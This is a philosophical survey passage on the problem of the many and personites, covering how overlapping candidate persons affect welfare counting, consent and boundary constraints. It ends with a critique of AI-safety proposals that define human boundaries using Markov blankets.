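Sebo's talk also suggests an answer to the bungee jumper case. He thinks closely connected minds still owe each other consideration as long as their beliefs, values, intentions and perspectives are partly separate. Two people who share a pleasure but disagree about jumping would have to reach a compromise. The candidates in the harness share one outlook, so by this test the jumper would not be imposing a risk on others as a driver does on pedestrians.

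### Looking for a better rule

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, looks for a general method of adding up welfare when minds have no sharp edges and can contain other minds. His main example is the "China brain", a thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to carry out the processes of a single brain. If this produces a collective mind, counting only the smallest minds leaves it out, and counting only the largest leaves out the citizens, who are still conscious. Counting both avoids these omissions but leaves open whether China minus one unimportant citizen is a further mind.

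Counting every system avoids arbitrary choices, but N particles form 2^N collections, including scattered ones such as half of my brain plus half of a stranger's brain on another continent. Tomasik considers allowing only connected systems, but this would still count my body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of my forehead, and astronomically many similar combinations.

He finds it more promising to describe the processes that a feeling requires and count only the smallest systems that carry them out. This excludes the cubic centimetre of air. It also excludes Ben's flakes, because they play no part in his pain. All 4,096 candidates contain the same smaller system that carries out the processes his pain requires.

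But there may be more than one smallest system. Suppose a pain requires any 99 of a certain 100 neurons. There are 100 ways to leave one neuron out, and each gives a system that can lose nothing more without ending the pain. The rule would count 100 sufferers in this brain, but only one in a brain with exactly 99 such neurons. The rule therefore excludes idle parts like flakes and air, but it can still leave many overlapping candidates inside the brain.

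Tomasik's own objection is that there may be far too many kinds of feeling to describe. He also considers doing without individuals, but measures such as the number of particles in the universe have little to do with ethics, and welfare seems to need somebody whose welfare it is. He ends up with a rough method, which is to count the most obvious individuals at each obvious level. This gives the right answer for Ann and Ben, but only because whoever is counting has already decided that each is one individual.

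### Many persons without borderline parts

In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan derive the problem about numbers from cases in which one person seems to split into several, so it can arise without loose flakes or stray atoms. Lewis defended the view in 1976 that the people who exist after a split were all there beforehand, sharing one body. On this view, they have exactly the same parts before the split, so the body's boundary doesn't distinguish them.

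Briggs and Nolan imagine six people dividing a cherry pie. One slice, a sixth of the pie, gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Equal slices seem fair. Then one of the six announces that doctors will split that person into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people are already sitting in that chair, so there are 105 at the table.

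If the hundred get the whole pie, each of them gains 31 units, or 3,100 in all, while the other five lose 160 between them. Maximising total enjoyment therefore requires the other five to go hungry. Maximising average enjoyment also requires this, since on these figures the average rises from 32 to 60. The result doesn't depend on any benefit after the split, by which time everyone may have forgotten the pie.

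Lewis could count only six people at the table, because he held that when we count people at a time, we count those who share all their parts at that time as one. Briggs and Nolan reply that someone who wants to make the world better wants to make it better across all times, and a method for counting people at one moment doesn't show how to do that. Almost-identity doesn't help either if the hundred go on to have long separate lives, because they then differ greatly over their whole lives.

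Briggs and Nolan suggest adding up the welfare of *person-stages* instead, which are short temporal parts of persons. The hundred share a single stage while they eat, so their enjoyment counts once. But this method values two lives equally if they contain equally happy stages in opposite orders, and some philosophers think that a life that improves is better than one that declines. The remedy also works only for people who share all their parts at the time. Ben's candidates differ now, so he has 4,096 overlapping stages at every moment, and adding up the welfare of stages would still favour him over Ann.

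In *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, Javier-Castellanos (2021) uses a simpler case. Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, there is one painkiller, and Manuel will later split in two. We seem to have no more reason to help him than her, but if two people already share his body, giving him the painkiller helps more people. One reply is that the two share a single pain. Javier-Castellanos argues that this reply fails, whereas Sebo's preference for counting a shared feeling once would support it.

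The number of persons in one place can also be infinite. Briggs and Nolan take from Lewis the example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes so much that no memories or character traits last longer than 137 years. If a person is a longest stretch of life linked by memories or character traits, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a different person. If time is also infinitely divisible, infinitely many people share his body on his 300th birthday. A method that averages welfare over everyone could then give no weight to two ordinary guests, and would allow any amount of torture to them to give Methuselah a small pleasure.

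Briggs and Nolan note that the problem of the many might also imply that there are infinitely many people in every chair. If every human being were the same infinite number of people, Ben would no longer outrank Ann, because he would not be more people than she is. But two patients would not be more people than one either, so hedonic beneficence would give no reason to help two rather than one.

Someone who maximises welfare could accept these verdicts and argue that our intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. This defence is reasonable for people who split, since hardly anyone does, but much weaker for the problem of the many, which would affect every hospital ward.

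### Constraints that do not count victims

The number of persons in one place doesn't affect a constraint if it forbids an act because the act wrongs someone, however many it wrongs. Suppose a surgeon may not cut into a protected person without consent, no matter how many lives it would save. If a scalpel enters Ben's core while he refuses, the surgeon has wronged at least one person. The constraint forbids this whether there is one person in the bed or 4,096. Ann has the same protection, although she has fewer candidates.

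The same holds for a constraint that forbids imposing more than a certain risk of wronging someone. If four separate people each independently face a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, the chance that at least one is hurt is about 4 in 1,000. If four candidates share a single 1 in 1,000 risk, so that either all or none are hurt, the chance remains 1 in 1,000.

A constraint loses this immunity if it permits one violation to prevent a larger number of violations, because we then have to count the violations. Duties of aid don't have the immunity either. Briggs and Nolan remark that followers of Kant, who don't think morality is about maximising welfare, can face the same problem if they think it better to help more people than fewer. The surgeon may not cut into Ann to help Ben, but a doctor with one painkiller violates neither patient's boundary by choosing between them, so the constraint doesn't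 apply and the number of persons helped can still determine who should get it.

A constraint is fully immune only if it holds even when breaking it would save a million ordinary people. Many who believe in constraints find that too strict. They can keep a threshold if they count each human being once, but then they need Roelofs's loose counting, or some other reason to deny that each candidate adds a separate claim.

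## Can overlapping candidates have conflicting interests?

The four candidates in the case of the two loose flakes share one brain and one set of wishes, so it hardly matters which of them a doctor asks for consent. But candidates can also differ in how long they last, and then what is good for one may be bad for another.

Lewis noted that the first and last moments of a life are borderline, so some candidates for a person begin or end slightly earlier than others. Suppose it is unclear whether a dying patient's last ten minutes, when awareness is fading, belong to the patient's life. An injection stings at once and brings relief only in those ten minutes. A candidate that includes those minutes gets the sting and the relief, while one that ends just before them gets only the sting.

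Conflicts of this kind are rare and small. Much larger ones arise if we must also consider *personites*, which are person-like things that coincide with a person for only part of the person's life. Mark Johnston named them and wrote two papers about them, in 2016 and 2017. Eric Olson had raised much the same problem in 2010 and called them *subpeople*. A personite that ends years before the person dies is not really a candidate for being that person, because it is plainly only a large part of a longer life, as House-minus is a large part of a house. It may still have as good a claim to protection as the person.

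### Shorter lives inside a longer one

According to the *worm theory*, which Lewis held, a person extends through time much as a road extends through space. A person is the longest aggregate of brief stages linked by memory, intention and other forms of psychological continuity. The stages up to the person's fortieth birthday are also linked in this way, and they make up a shorter object that thinks, plans and feels pain exactly as the person does until then. This object is a personite rather than a person, because it is not the longest such aggregate.

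Johnston argues that personites have moral status. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Every possible person has moral status.
2. If two things are intrinsically exactly alike, either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite is intrinsically exactly like some possible person.
4. Therefore every personite has moral status.

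Step 3 holds because the person could have died suddenly at forty, and their whole life would then have been just like that of the personite that ends at forty. For personites that begin late, Johnston imagines a person who comes into existence fully formed, as Athena did from the head of Zeus. Step 2 is plausible because whether a being deserves protection shouldn't depend on what happens after it has ceased to exist. Johnston connects step 2 with moral progress in an interview with The ORB, *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*. He says that people came to respect groups they had once excluded by recognising how alike they were, and that nothing is more like a person than a personite.

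Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, replies that similar reasoning would imply too many cats, because Tibbles minus his tail is just like a possible tailless cat. Kowalczyk suggests that an exact duplicate of something with an intrinsic property also has that property, unless the duplicate is part of a larger thing that has it. This resembles treating moral status as maximal, but it allows for one person inside another. Johnston imagines onion-like creatures whose twenty-one layers each have a separate conscious life. Kowalczyk can agree that every layer matters, provided the reason isn't its likeness to a free-standing person.

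This reply blocks the argument but leaves unexplained why a being that feels pain should count for nothing because something longer-lived feels it too. Kowalczyk answers that being the longest aggregate may matter simply because being a person matters. Similarly, if pain turned out to be the firing of one kind of nerve fibre, the slight difference between that kind and a similar one would matter, however trivial it had seemed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two kinds of fibre would differ in whether anyone hurts, whereas a person and a personite both hurt, if personites are conscious at all.

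### Who pays for the language course?

In Kowalczyk's version of one of Johnston's main examples, a man called Mark is going to spend three months in Budapest. He first takes a month-long Hungarian course, which he finds very hard, and once he arrives he is glad he took it. Suppose the course lowers his wellbeing by 10 units in June, and knowing the language raises it by 8 units in each month from July to September.

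| | June | July to September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | −10 | +24 | +14 |
| Personite that ends on 30 June | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Personite that ends on 31 July | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| Personite that begins on 1 July | 0 | +24 | +24 |

Mark should take the course, but two of the three personites lose by it. If he forced other people to work for a month so that he could have a better holiday, he would be exploiting them. He seems to be doing the same to the personite that ends on 30 June. Longenecker, in *Is Consequentialist Perdurantism in Moral Trouble?*, describes this as violating a right not to be used without informed consent or compensation. Someone who only adds up welfare can reply that the later personites gain more than the earlier ones lose, but a boundary constraint forbids that kind of trade.

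The problem affects nearly everything people do for their future. Noonan (2020), in *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?*, mentions a visit to the dentist, where a personite (a shorter-lived person-like thing) that ends tonight suffers the drill and never enjoys the healthy tooth. A child's complaint that homework is unfair would have some merit. Putting an overweight dog on a strict diet would also be questionable, since there would be shorter-lived dog-like things too.

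Punishment raises a problem about the past instead of the future. Suppose a woman robs a bank at thirty and goes to prison at thirty-five. A personite that began when she was thirty-one is imprisoned too, although it did not exist at the time of the robbery. *The existence of personites* (Eklund 2019) quotes Johnston's conclusion that "punishment is always collective punishment". Rewards likewise go to personites that did nothing to earn them. Kaiserman extends the problem to promises, because keeping one burdens personites that began after the person made it.

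### Persons who last only a moment

Kaiserman thinks the problem is serious for the worm theory but does not arise for a rival, the *stage theory*. The same stages and aggregates of stages exist on both theories, but the theories differ over which of them are persons. On the stage theory, Mark is a single momentary stage, and "Mark will be in Budapest" is true because a later stage continuous with him is there. Step 3 of Johnston's argument then fails, because a personite consists of many stages and a person is just one, so no personite is exactly like any possible person.

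One objection is that long aggregates deserve protection whether or not we call them persons. Kaiserman answers that a stage theorist has no reason to accept this, since the object made up of Kaiserman and Mick Jagger contains two things that matter morally but is not itself a third. Johnston also objected that the problem returns at a single moment, because there should be one momentary object here that has existed for years and another that has existed for only a few seconds. Kaiserman replies that there is only one object, which is related to earlier and later stages in several ways. We can truly say that it has existed for years or for seconds, depending on which relation we have in mind, and a theory of personal identity has to find the relation that matters morally.

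The stage theory has trouble counting people over a period. Strictly, it implies that a vast number of people have spoken in the last ten minutes, one for each speaking stage. Stage theorists therefore usually say that "person" in such contexts refers to long aggregates of stages. Kowalczyk objects that personites can then cause trouble again. Kaiserman could answer that the way we count speakers doesn't show which objects matter morally. That seems right, but then the claim that only stages matter is a moral claim, which a worm theorist could also make.

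### Benefits that come too late

*Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication*, a reply to Johnston, keeps the worm theory and accepts that personites have moral status, but denies that they go without compensation. In its example, Andrew endures graduate school for the sake of a happy career, and one of his personites, Andrew-minus, ends when graduate school does. A worm theorist normally says that Andrew will be happy because he has happy later stages. The reply applies the stage theorist's account of the future tense to Andrew-minus, on which Andrew-minus will be happy because a later personite continuous with it is happy.

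There is some independent reason to talk this way. Worm theorists who agree with Lewis that two people share a body before a split can still get a count of one by counting stages or short stretches of a life instead of whole persons. If we then want to say what will happen to the stretch we have counted, we need to mention later stages that are not part of it.

The reply's account of "will" is admittedly untidy. A personite will be happy if it has a later happy stage *or* if some later personite continuous with it has one. A more serious difficulty is that we can make Johnston's complaint without the future tense. No part of Andrew-minus enjoys the career. If somebody else's happiness still makes up for its hardship, this must be because continuity is what matters for compensation, and no analysis of tense can establish that.

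### An ethics that includes personites

Kowalczyk defends the view that continuity is what matters. If personites have the same moral status as persons, we can restate ordinary moral principles in terms of continuity between stages, which persons and personites both have. A benefit to one stage fully compensates for a burden on another if the two stages are continuous. A promise binds a later stage if that stage is continuous with the one that made it. Mark's months in Budapest therefore make up for June, whichever of the overlapping beings we consider. A matching principle for punishment would allow the bank robber's imprisonment.

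Johnston thinks such principles are biased against personites, because a benefit to someone else can compensate a personite, but only a benefit to the same person can compensate a person. Kowalczyk replies that a benefit to someone else can sometimes compensate a person too. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of Tweedle's brain into two bodies, and Lefty and Righty wake up. If Lewis was right, Lefty and Righty both existed before the operation and shared Tweedle's body. On Kowalczyk's principle, a benefit to Righty after the operation then fully compensates Lefty for a burden he bore before it.

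Following the principles can even benefit a personite at the person's expense. Tweedledee works hard in his twenties and can take either a one-month holiday at 35 or a two-month holiday at 45. At about 40, amnesia and changes of character weaken his links with his younger self, though not enough to make him a different person. If compensation depends on the *strength* of the links, the shorter holiday may compensate better for his early work. If he takes it, the personite that ends at 40 gets a month's holiday instead of none, and the person gets one month instead of two.

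So personites can have moral status without making prudence immoral. But then it no longer matters in itself whether the one who bears a burden also gets the reward. Kowalczyk thinks the view that this matters was always harder to justify than it seemed. Even if people were immaterial souls, we could ask why a later benefit should have to go to the *same* soul that suffered earlier.

### Denying that personites exist

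Many people will suspect that there are no personites. *Endurantists* hold that a person has no temporal parts and is wholly present at every moment of life, so they need not believe in an object that consists of the person's first forty years. Johnston argues that they can't avoid personites this way unless they believe in souls or something similar. Another community could replace "person" with a stricter word, so that a large enough psychological change ended one "person" and began another. Its members would not be mistaken, so Johnston infers that the shorter-lived beings they talk about exist.

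Noonan rejects the inference by imagining a use of "professor" on which a professor lasts as long as a university chair rather than as long as a human being. On this use, the Grote Professor in London was Canadian from 1988 to 1998, is British now, and did not exist between 1982 and 1988. A community could talk like this without error, but that wouldn't mean there was an extra thinking being with gaps in its existence. Its word might stand for nothing more than a list of people and dates. Johnston would have to show that something both meets the stricter community's conditions and has thoughts of its own, and Noonan finds no argument for that. This seems a good answer to the argument from language. However, endurantists give up the worm theory's straightforward account of how two people could share a body before a split, and Noonan regards that account as perhaps the best reason to believe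 in personites.

Eklund doubts that the non-existence of personites would settle the moral question. He imagines two communities that agree about what matter there is and where it is, but use different concepts of existence. "Personites exist" is true in the liberal community's language and false in the restrictive one's. The liberal community will think the other callous for ignoring the suffering of personites. If neither concept is better, the restrictive community can't defend itself by saying that personites don't exist in *its* sense. Sider holds that one concept of existence fits the structure of reality best. Eklund answers that such a concept would be better for explaining things, but that nothing follows about what matters morally.

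This worry also applies to Markosian's view that only one of the nearly identical collections of particles in a chair makes up anything. Eklund doesn't claim that personites have moral status, and allows that some other reply to Johnston may work. But if the worry is sound, Mark needs a moral reason for disregarding the personite that ends in June, such as Kowalczyk's principle about compensation, because an account of what exists isn't enough to justify disregarding it.

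### One consent for lives of different lengths

Under a boundary constraint, the dentist may not drill without consent. Every personite in the chair shares the patient's thoughts, so it may seem that each one consents. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, examines what beings in this position can want. In his example, two persons share a stage before a split, after which one soon dies and the other lives for many years. The shared stage does the thinking for both, so it can't want one thing for the first and something else for the second. If they don't know about the split, they may think "let me survive", but "me" then refers to neither of them. They can share a plural wish, either that at least one of them survives or that all of them do. Lewis thinks the weaker wish is the one that matters, because the one who lives on surely has what people ordinarily want from survival,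 even though the stronger wish has failed for both.

By the same reasoning, a personite that ends tonight cannot refuse while the patient agrees. But its agreement counts for little, because the patient agrees on the basis of the thought "I will be free of toothache tomorrow", which is false of the personite on the ordinary worm theory. Kowalczyk reports that Johnston denies that personites can give informed consent at all. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) suggests a different approach, based on the view that our beliefs about ourselves help determine our boundaries in space and time. On such a view, the patient's expectation of being there tomorrow might help settle whose consent it is.

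Shared thoughts do not prevent a conflict of interests when a personite begins too late to share them. Eklund describes someone who decides to live hard while young, knowing that illness will follow. A personite that begins after the enjoyment has ended gets only the illness, which it never agreed to. Similarly, if a patient signs a consent form and a personite begins while the patient is under anaesthetic, the personite wakes up in pain from an operation it never agreed to.

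If personites have moral status, one being's consent is not always valid for another that shares its body, and protecting one does not necessarily protect them all. A guardian who acts for the whole person will allow a dentist to drill a tooth. A guardian who acts only for a personite that ends tonight will forbid it, because that personite would feel the pain but not live to benefit. Requiring informed consent from every being that shares the body would protect them all, but it would also make dentistry impossible.

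A better rule would protect stages. Kowalczyk notes that an ethics that includes personites can still prohibit violent interference with a person-stage. We could add that consent carries forward from one stage to later stages continuous with it, as a promise does. The patient's signature then remains valid under the anaesthetic, and a stranger's signature never counts. This rule gives sensible results in all of these cases, but it requires us to give up the idea that each protected being must consent for itself.

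### Why loose flakes are different

Hardly any of this applies to candidates that differ only in their spatial parts. Johnston's argument may well imply that such candidates have moral status, as Kowalczyk observes, but it doesn't imply that their interests differ. The four candidates with the two loose flakes all feel the drill and are all free of toothache the next day, so the thought that persuades the patient to agree is true of each of them. Personites' interests conflict because burdens and benefits arrive at different times, and some personites miss one or the other. A candidate that lacks a flake of skin misses neither, because the flake feels nothing.

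There would be an exception if losing any part destroyed a candidate. A bath that washed off the first flake would then destroy the two candidates that include it but not the other two, so candidates that differed in the space they occupy would also differ in how long they last. But in Lewis's view, a living thing consists of different matter at different times, so a candidate that includes the flake today can survive without it tomorrow.

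## Do formal definitions of an agent's boundary pick out one candidate?

To obey a boundary constraint, a machine would need a definition of the boundary that it could apply without sharing our sense of what a person is. Several AI-safety researchers have tried to supply one. They define a living being by how influence and information pass between it and its surroundings, rather than by which particles it contains. On this approach, whether a loose flake of skin belongs to a person depends on what the flake does, which we could in principle measure.

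Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, wants AI systems to let living systems, including humanity as a whole, maintain their existence through their own decisions. Critch expects very different parties to be able to agree to respect boundaries, because a boundary can be defined using general concepts such as information and causation, without reference to anyone's particular tastes. Lakin, in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, suggests that keeping a being safe may largely mean preserving its boundary, as a bacterium survives only if its membrane does. Lakin offers this only as a bare minimum for what AI should do for people.

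The researcher known as davidad hopes to use boundaries in a plan for safe AI called the Open Agency Architecture. He doesn't think prohibitions on crossing boundaries would be enough. In a comment on Lakin's post, he accepts that someone could destroy all your food without crossing your boundary, so an AI system would also need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water.

### What a Markov blanket is

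These proposals build on the *Markov blanket*, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside and outside statistically independent. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, explains it with a diagram that amounts to this:

inside ⇄ boundary ⇄ environment

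Each of the three also influences its own future. Importantly, the inside and the environment do not directly influence each other. For example, when someone shines a light at you, the light affects your eyes, which affect your brain. If we already knew the exact state of your eyes and other senses, learning about the light would not help us predict the state of your brain.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, describe the standard way to find a Markov blanket. In a network of variables, arrows run from each variable (a "parent") to those that depend on it directly (its "children"). A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In one of their networks, a variable has two parents and two children, and the children have two other parents in total, so the blanket has six members.

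The blanket includes the children's other parents because independent causes can become evidence about each other once we observe their shared effect. Suppose a bell rings only when someone presses at least one of two buttons, and different people press them independently. Before we hear the bell, we can't learn anything about one button from the other. Once we hear it, if we learn that nobody pressed the first button, we can infer that somebody pressed the second.

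The recipe gives exactly one blanket for any inside we choose. But it works equally well for a person, half a person or a single droplet in a cloud, so it doesn't help us choose the inside.

### Critch's approximate version

Critch divides the state of the whole world into four parts, with nothing left out and nothing counted twice:

| Part | What it contains | Example for a person |
|---|---|---|
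| V, the "viscera" | The inside | Activity in the brain |
| A, the active boundary | Features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls | Speech and gestures |
| P, the passive boundary | Features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls | Light falling on the eye |
| E, the environment | Everything else | The lamp |

Two quantities measure how far a boundary falls short of a perfect blanket:

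Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Here Mut(X; Y | Z) is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much learning Y would improve our predictions of X if we already knew Z. It is zero if Y wouldn't help. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Agg combines the values for different times into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

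*Infiltration* is how much the environment at one moment helps to predict the inside and its actions at the next, beyond what we could predict from the inside and the boundary. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

Suppose the result of one fair coin toss gets into somebody's brain without passing through the senses. That step has one bit of infiltration. If nothing else leaks in across 1,000 steps, the maximum is one bit but the average is 0.001 bits. So a single sudden injury could count as a serious breach if Agg is the maximum, but a negligible one if Agg is the average.

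Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. For davidad, piercing a boundary means making an abstract model of the person and their surroundings predict less well than it otherwise would. Its predictions are compared with those of the best model that has the same parts but lets influence cross freely between them. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, because the model already includes influence through the senses. Covering somebody's house in concrete while they are inside probably does, because the model includes people being able to walk out into the street. Under either definition, we can judge how badly a given boundary has failed only after somebody has divided the world into parts.

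### Many boundaries are good enough

No real boundary is perfect. Lakin mentions that viruses in the air can affect people in ways they can't control, and that brain waves spread into the surroundings. So Critch requires only that the boundary approximately separate the inside from the environment.

That concession brings back the problem of the many, for processes instead of particles. Suppose a separate variable describes the state of each of the person's two loose flakes of skin. Each variable can go on the person's side of the line or in the environment, which gives four ways to divide the world. None leaks noticeably more than the others, so if one is an approximate blanket, presumably all four are.

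The number grows quickly. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose we start from one acceptable boundary and also accept any boundary that leaks at most 3d more, where d is some small amount of information. There are 100 peripheral variables, each of which we could move to the other side of the line. Moving any one of them adds at most d to the leakage, and the effects of several moves at most add up. Every boundary that we can reach by moving up to three variables then passes:

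| Variables moved | Number of boundaries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| Total | 166,751 |

With a slack of 10d, more than 19 trillion boundaries would pass. The limit on leakage is exact in both cases, so the trouble doesn't come from a vague limit. Two boundaries that pass can differ by six variables, although each differs from the starting point by only three. In this respect, they resemble Lewis's almost identical cats.

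Real leakage may not add up this simply, because taking one more variable into account can create a dependence as well as remove one, as in the example of the bell and its buttons. The true number of acceptable boundaries could therefore be smaller or larger, but there is no reason to expect exactly one.

Critch also requires the inside and the boundary to carry out together a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going, which might rule out some candidates. More exactly, there must be a *decision rule* that predicts the next state of V and A from the present state of V, A and P with little error, and the system's behaviour must not soon make that rule useless. This excludes a rock, and probably half a person. But a loose flake plays no part in anybody's decisions, so rules for the four candidates would predict almost equally well. Critch expects every decision rule to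 be somewhat wrong, so a slightly larger error can't disqualify a candidate.

The condition is more helpful with consent. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open to each other to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses each boundary, but neither organism violates the other's, because each opens according to its own decision rule. The four candidates' rules would permit and refuse the same things, since the same brain makes the decisions. But whether a stranger who took the first flake had crossed a boundary would still depend on the candidate.

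### Choosing the boundary that leaks least

If we chose the boundary with the least leakage, instead of accepting every boundary whose leakage is below some limit, we would choose the whole world. Its leakage is zero because nothing is outside it. Ruling out the whole world would not help much, because a person together with a well-sealed room may leak less than the person alone.

Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, proposes a more careful method. It starts with a graph in which the link between any two variables has a weight equal to their mutual information. An algorithm then cuts the graph in two where the total weight of the severed links is smallest. Each part must contain at least one variable, so the method can't select the whole world.

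A made-up graph has only four items: the rest of the body, the surrounding air and the two loose flakes. The body and the air share 0.3 bits, each flake shares 0.2 bits with the body and 0.2 with the air, and the flakes share nothing with each other. The cut that severs the least shared information, 0.4 bits, separates one flake from everything else, which is plainly not the boundary of a person.

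We could insist that the body and the air end up on different sides. All four candidates then tie at 0.7 bits. If the first flake loosens a little and its link with the body falls to 0.199 bits, the two candidates that exclude it move ahead by 0.001 bits. If the flake then swings back against the skin, they may fall behind.

The result also depends on which variables we use. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated a chemical reaction that forms round spots. Like simple organisms, the spots grow, divide, compete for a chemical they consume, and die. The statistical dependence between the interior of a spot and a ring just outside it was 0.075 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). Taking account of the concentrations of the chemicals at the spot's edge reduced this to 0.061 nats, but taking account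 of the *flow* of chemicals across the edge raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, much as the bell depends on both buttons.

Pearson then used a thicker boundary, which consisted of the flow together with a band of the surrounding chemicals. For comparison, the experiment included disks of the same size in places where there was no spot. The remaining dependence between the interior and what lay beyond the band was, in nats:

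| | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise. A band of 24 pixels, slightly more than the radius of a spot, separates a spot from its surroundings almost completely, but empty disks reach the same separation with a thinner band. With no band, the spots leak less than the empty disks, and with a band of 8 or 16 pixels, they leak more. Someone looking for the least leakage would therefore choose an organism or a patch with no organism in it, depending on how thick the band is.

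This is one chemical model, and Pearson compared average concentrations at a single instant, whereas Critch's formulas concern how one moment influences the next. Still, the spots are about as favourable as a test case could be, and low leakage doesn't reliably distinguish them from empty space.

The choice of φ matters for a similar reason. A person asleep in an empty room exchanges different things with the surroundings than the same person on a crowded train. The boundary that leaks least may therefore depend on whether φ gives most weight to sleeping alone or to train journeys.

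*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats a blanket as a matter of degree rather than as either present or absent. Its measure of separation, ρ, varies from place to place and equals 1 where the inside and outside are fully independent. This seems a more realistic picture of skin, but as with van Inwagen's degrees of parthood, someone still has to choose a cut-off.

Even if one candidate always leaked the least information, it would be hard to believe that a difference of 0.001 bits made it a person with rights while the other candidates, which share its brain, had none. The exclusion rule of integrated information theory faces the same objection.

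### Whose boundary is it?

Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that a Markov blanket alone could determine where an agent ends. They are criticising the *free energy principle*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things and other self-organising systems maintain themselves. Its supporters have used Markov blankets to argue about the boundaries of minds, organisms and the Earth's climate system.

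According to Bruineberg and colleagues, these arguments confuse "Pearl blankets" with "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a scientist's model that helps the scientist decide which variables to ignore, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare the difference to that between a map and its territory. So the mathematics of Pearl blankets, though sound, doesn't settle where anything really ends. Philosophical conclusions about real boundaries need Friston blankets, which require extra metaphysical assumptions, and the conclusions then rest mostly on those assumptions.

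One of their examples is Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles gather into a blob. The particles exert both mechanical and electrochemical forces on one another. To find a blanket, Friston used a network with an arrow from one particle to another only where the first affects the second electrochemically. Someone who also drew arrows for the mechanical forces might find a different blanket around the same blob.

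According to a published commentary responding to the paper, nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and relying on extra assumptions needn't be arbitrary. This seems right for scientific purposes. A physiologist studying heat loss and a psychologist studying attention can reasonably draw a person's boundary in different places. But neither scientist's purpose settles whether the stranger may take the flake, so the extra assumptions needed to answer that question would have to be moral ones.

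### An agent that can move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) presented a more basic objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable in a network describes a small region of space at one moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of these variables. Lakin's summary, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket around only the left region misses the grasshopper whenever it hops right, while a blanket around both regions always contains something besides the grasshopper.

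Learning which way the grasshopper went doesn't help, because a blanket is a feature of the whole probabilistic model before we learn the value of any variable. The only solution Demski saw was to start with a model that already has a variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But whoever builds such a model has already picked out the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

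John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because any quantities that make the two sides independent can form a blanket, not just a set of places in a network. These quantities can include the temperature and lighting of an animal's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, noting that it had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model.

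The reply accommodates moving agents, but Demski pointed out that causal features are hard to recover if blankets no longer come from a causal network. One such feature is the difference between input and output, which Critch's active and passive boundaries require. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is.

That missing account matters most for the problem of the many, because "the temperature of the skin" is a very slightly different quantity depending on whether the skin includes the first loose flake. A blanket that moves with the skin picks out one candidate no better than the word "skin" does.

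### Algorithms that search for boundaries

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm that looks for boundaries in data, so that we don't have to decide in advance where an agent is. They acknowledge that every microscopic element has a Markov blanket at every moment, and that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. The number is even larger if blankets can move, as those of flames and organisms do. Beck and Ramstead conclude that choosing among blankets takes an additional principle, and they propose parsimony, which favors the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

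Beck and Ramstead's algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time. It labels each element as part of an object, part of the object's boundary or part of the environment, and it learns simple rules for how the three interact. Labels can change, but an element can only pass from the object to the environment through the boundary. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each simulation and reported the run with the best score, which rewards simplicity and a good fit to the data.

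One simulation was of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and makes the one at the far end swing out. The algorithm commonly found two solutions. In the more frequent one, the object is whichever ball is moving, the environment is the balls at rest, and the boundary exists only for an instant at each collision. In the other, the resting balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead observe that people also see the toy in these two ways.

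In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object, but sometimes it chose the burned stretch behind the flame. The flame scored much better, so parsimony can settle the choice between very different divisions. Parsimony is much less likely to settle the choice between candidates for a person that differ by a flake, because the simplest description of how people behave doesn't include loose flakes.

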